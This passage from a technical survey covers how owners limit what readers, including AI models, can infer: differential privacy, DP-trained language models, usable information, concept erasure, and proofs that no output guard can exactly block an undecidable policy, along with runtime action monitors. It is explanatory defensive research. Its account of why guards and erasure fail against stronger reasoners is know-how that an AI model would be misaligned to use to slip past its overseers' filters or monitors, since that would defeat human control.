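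A hospital can publish the number of infected patients in this way by adding random noise from a *Laplace distribution*. The density of the noise falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit of distance from zero. One patient's record changes the true count by at most 1, so it changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1, the published figure is off by 1 on average, which hardly matters if the count is in the hundreds.

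Now suppose an observer knows every record except Smith's and thinks there is a 10% chance that Smith is infected:

1. The odds of infection are 1 to 9.
2. By Bayes' rule, seeing an output multiplies these odds by the probability of the output if Smith is infected, divided by its probability if he is not.
3. The two possible databases differ only in Smith's record, so with ε = 1 this factor is at most e, or about 2.72.
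4. The new odds are at most 2.72 to 9, which is a probability of 2.72/11.72, or about 23%.

The limit would be about 11% with ε = 0.1, 45% with ε = 2 and 99.7% with ε = 8. This calculation treats two databases as neighbours if they differ only in the value of one record. Dwork and Naor's definition instead compares a database with and without a record. Changing a value then takes two steps, a removal and an addition, so with ε = 1 the observer's belief could rise to 45%.

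Differential privacy suits statistics about many people much better than facts about one. Suppose the company in the running example protected each employee's row with ε = 1 and still answered the query office(John). If John were equally likely to be in any of eight rooms, the best possible method would return the right room only 28% of the time.

Two properties make the definition convenient. Privacy losses add up, so two releases with ε = 1 together satisfy ε = 2. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that no computation on the output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again. Many systems use a looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality.

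Checking whether an arbitrary program is differentially private is harder than checking noninterference. Marco Gaboardi, Kobbi Nissim and David Purser showed in 2020 that, even for programs without loops, a checker has to search for the worst pair of neighbouring databases and count the random choices that lead to each output. Engineers usually avoid the problem by building programs from parts whose ε they already know.

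### When records are connected

The 23% limit applies to an observer who already knows everyone else's record. An observer who knows less can learn more about Smith, because the output also contains information about people whose records resemble his. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016) studied how much more in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*. They call a method ν-*inferentially private* for a person if no output can multiply an observer's odds between any two possible values of that person's data by more than e^ν.

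If records are independent, ν equals ε. If the database includes Athena and a twin whose record always matches hers, ν can be 2ε, since changing Athena's record means changing both. With n matching records, including Athena's, ν can be nε. For ten such records and ε = 1, the odds can grow by a factor of about 22,000.

Ghosh and Kleinberg also found an exact formula for yes-or-no data with *positive affiliation*. This means roughly that one person's "yes" never makes another person's "yes" less likely, whatever the remaining people answered. The table applies the formula to two siblings, each equally likely to be infected, with ε = 1.

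| How often the siblings' records agree | Largest factor by which the odds can grow | A 50% belief can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 2.72 | 73% |
| 60% | 3.27 | 77% |
| 90% | 5.91 | 86% |
| 100% (twins) | 7.39 | 88% |

Ghosh and Kleinberg proved that the ordinary method of adding Laplace noise to a count reaches these limits, so it is as bad as any method with the same ε can be.

For larger groups, Ghosh and Kleinberg measured the influence of one person's record on another's. It is half the logarithm of the largest factor by which changing the first record can change the probability of a value in the second, with all other records fixed. If the influences on each person add up to at most t, and t is less than 1, then ν is at most 2ε/(1 − t). To keep ν at or below 1, a policy-maker can therefore require ε = 1/4 if t is 0.5, but needs ε = 1/20 if t is 0.9. When t exceeds 1,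 the ratio of ν to ε may have no limit. They showed that the mathematics matches that of magnets, which can change state abruptly at a certain temperature. Similarly, a slight increase in the connections between people can make inferential privacy collapse suddenly.

These results let an owner turn a differential privacy guarantee into a limit on what observers can infer, provided the owner can bound the connections between records. Geneticists can estimate these connections for families in a genetic database, but nobody has such estimates for the billions of documents about overlapping people and events in a language model's training data.

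### Is a statistical inference a breach of privacy?

Even when records are independent, an observer can learn something from a study about a person who took no part in it. Ten experts on privacy and cryptography defended such inferences in a public dispute over the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau planned to publish its figures with differential privacy, and Kenny and colleagues tested the effect by using names and addresses to predict the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. The predictions were as accurate with the differentially private figures as with the 2010 census data, and they concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

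Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that differential privacy is supposed to allow such predictions. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a Mr S smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk. Researchers established the link before Mr S was born, so they used no data about him. Calling this a violation of his privacy would, they wrote, "define science to be a privacy attack". They also pointed out that the prediction of a voter's race changes if the voter moves house, because the prediction is based on a relationship between names, places and ethnicity rather than on the voter's census form.

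Others hold that people have a claim over what organisations infer about them, whatever data the inference came from. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 for a "right to reasonable inferences". Under this right, an organisation would have to justify its data and method before drawing a high-risk inference about someone, and that person could challenge the result. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner can count as processing data about sexual orientation, because readers can infer the official's orientation from the name. The sociologists Karen Levy and danah boyd, whom Ghosh and Kleinberg cite, argue that laws built around the individual cannot deal with data that connect people to one another.

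A database owner can also write this view into a security policy. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2017) describes Carl, a smoker who has not told a group of researchers whether he has lung cancer. In its simplified model, everyone starts with a 5% risk, smoking adds 25 percentage points and each parent with the disease adds 15. A researcher who knows only that Carl smokes puts his risk at 30%. If both his parents joined the study and have cancer, reading their records raises this to 60%. The paper's system lets the owner set a limit, such as 50%, on any researcher's belief that Carl has cancer. It tracks what each user should believe after every answer and checks each new query against the limit. The protection depends on the owner's model of what users know at the start and how they reason, as Dwork and Naor's theorem would suggest.

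Bun and colleagues ask whether the result would have been different without Mr S's record, and since it would not, they hold that the study did him no wrong. Someone who claims a right over inferences asks what an insurer now believes about Mr S and what the insurer may do with that belief. On this view, he needs a different kind of protection because withholding his data would not have prevented the inference. Both views can be right, since a society can publish the link between smoking and cancer and still forbid insurers to use it.

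An owner who wants to keep an AI model from reaching a restricted conclusion is closer to the second position. A rule against inferring a customer's illness from purchases still applies when the model learned the connection from other people's purchases. Differential privacy was not meant to enforce such a rule, and the successful census predictions show that it doesn't.

### Language models trained with differential privacy

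Developers usually apply differential privacy to a language model while training it. In ordinary training, each batch of text produces a small adjustment to the model's numerical parameters. In the private method, DP-SGD, the developer computes a separate adjustment for each example in the batch, shrinks any that exceed a set size, sums them and adds random noise. This limits how much any one example can affect the finished model.

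Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model it released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes it as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Leaving δ aside, an observer who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular sequence was in the training data can become at most 45% sure after studying the model.

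The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 *tokens* (the words and word fragments that a model reads), not a person or document. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mixture repeats some documents up to seven times, with each repeat counted as a separate unit. The standard bound for a group of seven units is ε = 14, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of more than a million. A person mentioned on hundreds of web pages has even less formal protection.

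The VaultGemma Team prompted its model with the beginnings of about a million training samples and found that it reproduced none of the continuations. Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested passages that occur at least five times in a public collection of text, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained without differential privacy. Diwan and colleagues could not see Google's training data, so they could not confirm that the passages came from it. But the result is consistent with the differential privacy guarantee, which weakens as a text recurs.

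Training with differential privacy gave VaultGemma much lower quality. The table compares it with Google's Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size, and OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019, both trained without differential privacy. The results for science articles come from Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, who had each model write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check the statements in them.

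| Test (score in per cent) | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 39.8 | 11.2 | 6.0 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 61.0 | 39.1 | 47.9 |
| Correct statements in science articles | 50.4 | 39.5 | 39.1 |

The VaultGemma Team put the gap at roughly five years of progress. The science result is especially poor because the articles were probably in VaultGemma's training data and were published after GPT-2 was trained. Gemma 2 2B, which has about twice as many parameters as VaultGemma but was trained on the same data mixture, scored 50.3.

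Ramesh and colleagues also trained small models on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, a pre-trained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. This experiment used little data, and noise does less damage when a developer can average it over large batches, such as VaultGemma's, which held about 518,000 sequences each.

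Work since VaultGemma has concentrated on *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presented Google's tools for protecting a company's own fine-tuning data, and *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies differential privacy to a model that completes programmers' code. Differential privacy applied during fine-tuning does not cover anything the model learned before. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on articles about recent AI products. Before fine-tuning, it got 32.9% of its statements right. Afterwards it got 37.7% right without differential privacy, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8, so the stricter setting left no measurable gain. Even ε = 8 is a weak guarantee, because it allows an observer's belief to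 rise from 10% to 99.7%.

The protected unit also varies between projects. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) protects the preferences people express when comparing a model's answers. In October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a system for learning from data on users' devices, with privacy guarantees that outsiders can verify. Two systems with the same ε can therefore offer very different protection, depending on whether the unit is a preference, a passage of text or everything on someone's phone.

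Differentially private training bounds the effect of any one training item on the model, but not what the model learns from all of them together. If thousands of records show that people with a certain illness buy certain products, a model trained with a small ε can learn the pattern, because removing any one record would barely change it. The model can then apply the pattern to a customer whose purchases appear in a prompt. The guarantee doesn't cover the prompt, and it would still hold if the model made this inference every time.

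## Inference by a reasoner with limited computing power

Suppose the company in the running example encrypts the position of mars with its network administrator's public key and publishes the result. Anyone can encrypt a message with this key, but only the administrator has the private key that decrypts it. A reader with unlimited time could use the public key to encrypt every possible room number with every possible string of the random padding that encryption programs add, until one result matched the published ciphertext. The ciphertext and the public key therefore determine where mars stands, so its position is derivable, publishing the ciphertext violates noninterference, and all 3 bits of the secret have leaked. The company may still reasonably publish the ciphertext if cryptographers believe that no reader can finish this search or find a shortcut.

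Logic and classical information theory assume a reader with unlimited computing power. An owner who needs only the rule "not derived" can rely on the reader's computing limits, but has to state those limits.

### What a reasoner's own procedure can answer

In the standard logic of knowledge, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation that fits the agent's information. Such an agent knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, including the content of this ciphertext, a property logicians call *logical omniscience*. *Algorithmic Knowledge*, by Halpern, Moses and Vardi, calls this standard kind of knowledge *implicit knowledge* and adds a second kind for what an agent can actually work out.

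In one model of algorithmic knowledge, an agent's state consists of the data it holds and the algorithm it uses. Given a statement, the algorithm examines the data and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has *algorithmic knowledge* of the statement exactly when the answer is "Yes". "No" means that the agent does not know the statement to be true, and "?" means that the algorithm could not decide. An algorithm is *sound* if its "Yes" and "No" answers are always right, and *complete* if it never returns "?". If it is both, algorithmic and implicit knowledge are the same.

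Deciding whether one formula of propositional logic follows from another is coNP-complete, so a complete procedure often takes too much computation. A practical system may instead use a faster procedure that is sound but sometimes returns "?".

Two users know that John uses mars, that he sits in A626 and how the programmer defined "office". One user's algorithm only looks up stored statements, so it returns "?" when asked whether mars is in A626. The other user's algorithm substitutes equal terms for each other and returns "Yes". Both users have implicit knowledge of the answer, but only the second has algorithmic knowledge of it. A rule that a fact must be "not derivable" restricts implicit knowledge, while a rule that it must be "not derived" restricts algorithmic knowledge.

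Halpern and colleagues point out that someone who sends an encrypted message usually knows what an eavesdropper has seen, but not which algorithm the eavesdropper has. Similarly, an AI developer can list the documents in a prompt but cannot work out the model's algorithm from its billions of parameters. The algorithm an agent uses may also depend on what it has just read, so a prompt that explains a method of deduction could give a model algorithmic knowledge it previously lacked.

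*Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* (Halpern and Pucella, 2012) shows how much a security analysis depends on the algorithm the attacker is assumed to use. Analysts commonly assume an attacker who can combine and replay messages and decrypt them with known keys, but do nothing else. In a deliberately absurd example, a program sends its secret key over the network one bit at a time. Analysts using the standard model cannot conclude that an eavesdropper who saw every bit knows the key, because the assumed attacker has no step for putting the bits together. Halpern and Pucella's framework lets an analyst add that step, or the ability to guess keys, so that the modeled attacker can learn more from the same messages.

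A yes-or-no account of what an algorithm can infer leaves out how much computation the inference takes. Soysal's *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge* counts an agent as knowing only what she can *easily* and correctly compute, and can therefore act on. By this standard, a model that could locate Mars only after a week of computation would not yet know where Mars is.

### Usable information

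Algorithmic knowledge concerns one reasoner and definite answers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure in bits what a whole class of reasoners can extract. Let V be a class of predictors. Each predictor f takes an input x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to every possible value y of the secret. Its loss is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the true value. The *V-entropy* of the secret Y given the input X is the lowest average loss that predictors in V can achieve:

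H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of the average of log₂(1/f[x](y)).

("Inf" covers classes whose predictors approach a lowest loss without reaching it.) H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity when the predictors receive no input. The *usable information*, or V-information, is the reduction in loss that the input makes possible:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals Shannon's mutual information, the quantity behind Shannon leakage.

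Suppose the building has two floors and the company releases two facts. The first, a, is 1 if John sits upstairs and 0 if he sits downstairs. The second, b, is 1 if mars is on a different floor from John and 0 if it is on the same floor. All four combinations are equally likely. So mars is upstairs exactly when a and b differ.

Let V contain only predictors that multiply each input by a fixed weight, add the results and a constant, and convert the sum into a probability. No choice of weights improves the prediction. When John is upstairs, mars is upstairs if b is 0 and downstairs if b is 1, so any weight on a that helps in one case does at least as much harm in the other. The best such predictor always answers 50%, so its loss is 1 bit with or without the inputs, and the usable information is 0. If V also contains a predictor that checks whether a and b differ, the loss with the inputs falls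 to 0 and the usable information is 1 bit.

Suppose a clerk adds a third column, c, which is 1 when a and b differ. A weighted sum can read the answer directly from c, so the usable information for the weaker class rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the Shannon information stays at 1 bit. The data processing inequality therefore does not hold for usable information, because computation can make information usable to a reader that could not use it before. Xu and colleagues give encryption as another example. A class of ordinary language-processing programs gets almost no usable information from an encrypted text but a great deal from the decrypted one. A language model does what the clerk did when it writes out an intermediate result and then reads it back.

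Usable information also depends on direction, unlike Shannon's mutual information, which is symmetric. If a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, its input contains far more usable information about its output than the output contains about the input.

Usable information is practical to check because an analyst can estimate it from examples. If the class of predictors, V, is not too complex, the error typically halves when the number of examples quadruples, whereas Shannon information is notoriously hard to estimate for data with many dimensions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) includes a conditional version, which measures how much an input adds when the predictors already have another variable. But every estimate applies only to the stated class. Adding predictors to V never raises the lowest achievable loss, so if V already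 contains the best guess that ignores the input, enlarging V either increases the usable information or leaves it unchanged.

### What a dataset holds for a reader with a time limit

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure everything a time-limited reader can learn from a dataset, without choosing a target. They consider programs P that can compute probabilities for the data X within a time limit T, and pick the one that minimises

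length of P in bits + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The length of the selected program is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure the reader can learn. The other term, evaluated for the same program, is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to the reader.

A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed, say of 256 bits, into a million bits that no efficient program can tell from coin tosses. The output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, because the seed determines all of it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for efficient programs without the seed, the output of a secure generator has nearly as much time-bounded entropy as it has bits, and almost no epiplexity.

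They also trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, looks like after 48 rounds of a simple updating rule. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 as they received more computing power. All three rules fit in a few lines of code, so an owner who knows that a simple process produced the data still cannot tell how much a reader will learn from them.

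A larger computing budget usually raises the epiplexity of a dataset and lowers its time-bounded entropy, although Finzi and colleagues found exceptions. A later model with a larger budget may therefore find patterns in data that looked like noise to an earlier one. Epiplexity does not measure whether those patterns bear on a restricted conclusion, so an owner would have to test for that separately.

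### Limiting the length of a derivation

A limited reasoner can also be described by the longest proof it can find. An owner could treat a restricted statement S as safe if it has no proof of at most n symbols. Even in a theory where derivability is undecidable, a program can decide this by checking every string of that length or shorter, because there are finitely many. With 50 different symbols and n = 100, there are about 10^170 strings to check.

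A much better method probably doesn't exist. Buss proved that deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete, even in propositional logic. The owner wants to confirm that no such proof exists, which is a coNP-complete problem. Kurt Gödel raised the question in a letter to John von Neumann in March 1956. Urquhart writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that the letter can be regarded as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem. Gödel claimed, and Buss proved, that the time needed cannot grow more slowly than n. Any stronger lower bound depends on the conjecture that P and NP differ.

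The owner also has to choose n, and in an undecidable theory no computable function of a statement's length, however fast it grows, gives a value large enough to catch every leak. Suppose f were such a function, so that every derivable statement of length m had a proof of at most f(m) symbols. A program could then decide whether a statement of length m is derivable by computing f(m) and checking whether any string up to that length is a proof of it. But no program can decide this for every statement in an undecidable theory. In the counter-machine example, the direct derivation of S has one step for each step of the machine's run, and a machine with a few dozen instructions can run for longer than the age of the universe before it halts.

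The effect of a length limit also depends on what the reasoner can do in one step. Suppose a loop in the counter machine moves a million units from y to x, one at a time. A reasoner that applies the rules one by one needs at least a million steps to get through the loop, but one that has proved by induction that the loop adds y to x can skip to the end. Gödel observed in 1936 that moving to a stronger logical system can shorten some proofs by more than any computable function chosen in advance. A limit of n symbols set for one reasoner may therefore fail to block conclusions that a reasoner with better lemmas can reach easily.

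### Why a guarantee about limited reasoners expires

A bound on usable information, an incomplete algorithm and a maximum proof length all give the owner a guarantee relative to a class of reasoners. The argument that such guarantees expire runs as follows:

1. A check has established that no reasoner in class V can draw the restricted conclusion from the permitted inputs.
2. The inputs still determine the conclusion or make it more likely, so some possible reasoner outside V could draw it.
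3. The inputs stay available. The owner cannot recall published data, and a developer usually gives a new model the same documents as the old one.
4. The reasoners in use come to include some outside V, as developers find better algorithms and use more computing power.
5. The check does not cover these reasoners, so the owner has no guarantee about them until someone repeats it for a larger class.

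This shows that the guarantee lapses, but the secret may still be safe. A new model may be better at almost everything and still fail at this one inference. The secret leaks only if the growing class of reasoners comes to include one that succeeds. In the example of the two floors, the first reader who can compare two bits succeeds, but with a good cipher it may be that no reasoner ever does.

The argument also depends on the inputs containing the conclusion. If the inputs are statistically independent of the secret, even given everything else the reasoner knows, it cannot use them to improve its guess, however much computing power it has or later gains.

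The signature scheme HAWK shows how quickly confidence based on known reasoners can disappear. In a digital signature scheme, the holder of a secret key signs messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. The public key determines a working secret key, so security depends entirely on how hard it is to compute such a secret key from the public key. HAWK was a candidate in a US government competition for signatures that resist quantum computers. Its design was public, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

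On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK. The model worked with one researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage fees. The attack halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed the scheme. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), published by Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers work, describes the finding as a sign both of AI's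 promise and of how hard it is to make digital security last.

HAWK had not changed since the reviews, and the attack needed no new mathematics. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, explains that the attack extends well-known tools through more thorough work. Human experts could have found it, so their failure to do so in two years was weaker evidence of security than it seemed.

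This case differs from the argument above because the figure of 2^64 operations for breaking the smallest version was an estimate based on the best known attack, not a proven minimum. The estimate was wrong from the start. A theorem about a class of reasoners stays true after better reasoners appear, but it does not apply to them. The owner of a secret is equally exposed in both cases, but only an estimate based on known attacks can fail without any change in the readers' abilities, because someone may already have found a better attack and not disclosed it.

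### Can hardness assumptions outlast stronger reasoners?

Cryptographers can reply that their best guarantees cover reasoners nobody has built yet. In a *security reduction*, they prove that any efficient program able to read the encrypted messages could be converted into an efficient program for solving some mathematical problem H. If H has no efficient solution, then neither a person with a computer nor a future AI model can read the messages efficiently. The class V then contains every polynomial-time program, and becoming more intelligent does not take a model out of that class. The owner can also offset faster hardware by using a longer key. If the best attack on a k-bit key takes 2^k operations, 30 extra bits offset a reader a billion times faster.

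Parts of the July 2026 results support this reply. The attack on HAWK still takes exponential time, so doubling the key length would restore the original security, though it would also remove much of the efficiency that made the scheme attractive. Anthropic also reported that the model made the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened version uses 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the improved attack would still need about 2^89 operations and 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, and it does not work on the full cipher.

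The guarantee depends on the assumption that H is hard, and nobody has proved hardness for any problem that cryptographers use. Such a proof would also show that P and NP differ. A stronger reasoner might refute the assumption. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* considers public-key systems more exposed than ciphers like AES, because public-key systems depend on a few neatly structured problems that too few people have studied. A theorem about polynomial time also gives little information about how hard a particular key is to break. The smallest version of HAWK became practical to attack even though no polynomial-time attack on the scheme had appeared. A reader can also store a ciphertext today and decrypt it later if someone finds a better method.

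Even a perfect cipher would not stop a model from drawing most restricted conclusions, because encryption protects data only from readers without the key. A shop can encrypt its customers' purchases against outsiders, but a model that uses them to recommend products has to read the decrypted list. Nobody has shown that inferring an illness from that list is as hard as solving a problem believed to be computationally hard. There is no reason to expect it to be, since purchases follow from people's needs and are not designed to resist inference as ciphertexts are.

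### A guarantee that a developer can check: linear guardedness

For some simple classes of reasoners, checking what they can infer takes little more than computing averages. Neural networks represent a text or an image as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. *Concept erasure* alters embeddings so that a stated class of predictors can no longer recover some attribute, such as a person's gender. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines embeddings as *guarded* against a class V of predictors if the V-information from the embeddings to the attribute, meaning the information that predictors in V can use, is below a small number ε.

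Embeddings are *linearly guarded* against an attribute when no weighted sum of their coordinates predicts it better than a guess that ignores the embedding. *LEACE* (2023) shows that this holds exactly when every group defined by the attribute has the same average embedding. If the attribute is an illness, for example, the average over ill people must equal the average over healthy people.

The main part of the proof uses the fact that, for the usual convex losses, a predictor's average loss over a group is at least the loss of its average prediction. Because the predictor is a weighted sum, its average prediction for a group equals its prediction for the group's average embedding. Replacing every embedding with its group's average therefore never increases the loss. If all groups have the same average, this replacement gives the predictor the same input for everyone, so it does no better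 than a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, putting a small weight on the difference improves on the best constant guess.

The LEACE method makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. It replaces each embedding x with

x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average embedding. The matrix W rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no attribute, there is at most one such direction. Suppose embeddings have two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and ill customers average (3, 1) while healthy ones average (1, 1). LEACE then gives everyone the same first coordinate, the overall average, and leaves the second coordinate alone. A developer can apply the method at every layer of a language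 model.

The two facts about mars show how weak this guarantee can be. When mars is upstairs, (a, b) is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and when it is downstairs, (a, b) is (0, 0) or (1, 1). Both groups average (½, ½), so the data are already linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. A very small neural network can still tell which floor mars is on by comparing the two bits.

A classifier can leak the erased attribute even if it uses only weighted sums. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a yes-or-no classifier of this kind reveals at most ε about the attribute, but they also showed that this protection can fail completely when the classifier has more than two categories. In their example, embeddings form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, and the attribute is the same in opposite quadrants. A four-way classifier computes one weighted sum per quadrant and picks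 the largest, which identifies the quadrant and therefore the attribute. No single sum helps a linear predictor find the attribute, but picking the largest is a nonlinear operation. Language models choose among tens of thousands of next tokens in a similar way, so erasing a concept just before that choice does not ensure that the output is free of it.

### What erasure leaves behind for a reader who knows more

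Erasure can also fail because of what the reader already knows. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, consider a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs. Some X-rays also show a chest tube, which reveals past treatment that the hospital wants to keep private. In their data, a tube appears in 39% of the images with a collapsed lung and about 1% of the others, so a reader can infer a good deal about the tube from the diagnosis alone. The paper uses the term *conditional leakage* for any information about the tube that the embedding adds to the diagnosis.

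LEACE's goal, linear guardedness, provably conflicts with preventing conditional leakage whenever the attribute and the permitted diagnosis are associated. Suppose a weighted sum helps to detect collapsed lungs, and rescale it so that it averages 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest. Suppose also that it leaks nothing more about whether an image shows a tube, so that within each diagnosis group its average is the same with and without one. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so the sum averages 0.88 with a tube and 0.11 without. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal, so the hospital must give up the linear signal for the diagnosis or accept some linear leakage within at least one diagnosis group.

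Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each diagnosis group instead of over all patients. The table shows the results for embeddings from a model trained on chest X-rays. Each score is the chance that a predictor ranks a random image with the feature above a random image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the tube, both images have the same diagnosis.

| Task | Original embeddings | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
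|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a collapsed lung, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detect a collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Infer the tube, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Infer the tube, better of linear attacker and neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE makes linear detection of collapsed lungs much worse, but giving the attacker a small neural network still raises the tube score from 0.606 to 0.771. TC-LEACE restores most of the lost accuracy but doesn't stop the stronger attacker any better. The LEACE release would have passed two common audits. In the first, a linear predictor tested on the data used to fit the eraser scores exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. In the second, an attacker who sees only the embeddings scores 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so the embeddings seem to add nothing.

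The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the eraser. In a second experiment, with 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, linear attackers scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on new images after LEACE, depending on the model that produced the embeddings. Small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

Even removing every statistical trace of the attribute, including nonlinear ones, would not stop a reader with the right background knowledge from inferring it. He and colleagues describe an embedding that records only whether two independent, equally likely yes-or-no facts differ. Like the hint about Smith's infection, it reveals nothing about either fact until the reader learns the other. For data that nonlinear attackers may see, He and colleagues recommend either nonlinear erasure within each diagnosis group, which they do not provide, or controls outside the embeddings,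 such as restricting who may receive them.

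## Filtering answers, and what a refusal reveals

A developer who cannot stop a model from reaching a restricted conclusion can still try to stop the model from stating it. This is the rule "not stated". The usual tool is a guard, a program that reads each output and passes or blocks it. In the running example, the model might work out that mars is in A626, and the guard would block any message that names the room.

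A guard can err by passing a forbidden output or by blocking a permitted one. Avoiding both errors is harder than avoiding either one alone, and for some policies it is impossible.

### When a perfect guard exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, treat a policy as a set of forbidden strings. A language model takes a prompt and a series of random choices and returns a string. A guard sees the prompt and the output and always reaches a verdict. It is *exact* if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every other one. They proved in November 2026 that if a model can emit every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. The proof is short:

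1. If an algorithm decides the policy, the owner can use it as the guard, and it is exact.
2. Now suppose an exact guard exists, and take any string w. Run the model on every prompt with every series of random choices, in a fixed order, until some run produces w. This search always ends, because the model can emit any string.
3. Give the guard w and the prompt that produced it. The guard blocks w exactly when w is forbidden. Steps 2 and 3 together are therefore an algorithm that decides the policy.
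4. If the policy is undecidable, every guard errs on infinitely many strings. If a guard erred on only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of those strings with the right verdicts, and the corrected procedure would decide the policy.

When the policy is undecidable, therefore, a guard that never passes a forbidden output must block infinitely many permitted ones. Using a second language model as the guard doesn't help, because the proof applies to any program. Letting the guard make random choices doesn't help either, because for any undecidable policy it will be wrong at least half the time on some output.

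The assumption that the model can emit every string is strong. A model that gives every token a nonzero probability at every step would satisfy it if its outputs had no length limit, but many systems rule out unlikely tokens. Amer and colleagues show that an exact guard is impossible even under the weaker assumption that the model can emit the strings that encode some undecidable problem.

### Phrases, arithmetic, programs and actions

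A ban on particular phrasings is decidable. A guard can check the text in one pass for a finite list of phrases, or for any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. These patterns can include some context, so the guard can, for example, forbid a word unless a certain other word follows it.

A ban on false statements of arithmetic is undecidable if it covers every sentence about whole numbers that uses addition, multiplication and words like "all" and "some". Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can list all the true sentences without also listing some false ones. So no search can confirm every permitted output, and no search can confirm every forbidden one. The ban is decidable if the sentences can use addition but not multiplication.

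A policy that judges programs by what they do is also undecidable. Suppose the policy forbids programs that delete a certain file. For any program, one can write a second that simulates it and deletes the file only if the simulation ends, so an exact guard would solve the halting problem. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) had already used Rice's theorem to show that no filter can reliably sort program descriptions by what the programs do. An exact guard is possible if the model writes only programs that stop within a number of steps the guard can compute from their text, since the guard can then run each one to the end.

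The same argument applies to messages that would lead their recipient to do harm, if the recipient has unlimited time and memory and carries out exactly any program the message contains. People do not follow instructions this way, and Amer and colleagues say their result "is not a theorem about persuasion".

Controlling actions is easier than judging the text that leads to them. A *monitor* watches a program while it runs and can stop it before each action. The monitor can protect the file by stopping any program that is about to delete it. It doesn't have to predict anything, so it can be exact even though no guard can tell from the text which programs would delete the file. This works only if the owner lists the forbidden actions and the monitor sees every action in time to stop it.

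Stating a restricted conclusion is also an action, but a monitor has no advantage over the guard in blocking it, because the monitor must also classify the message before delivery.
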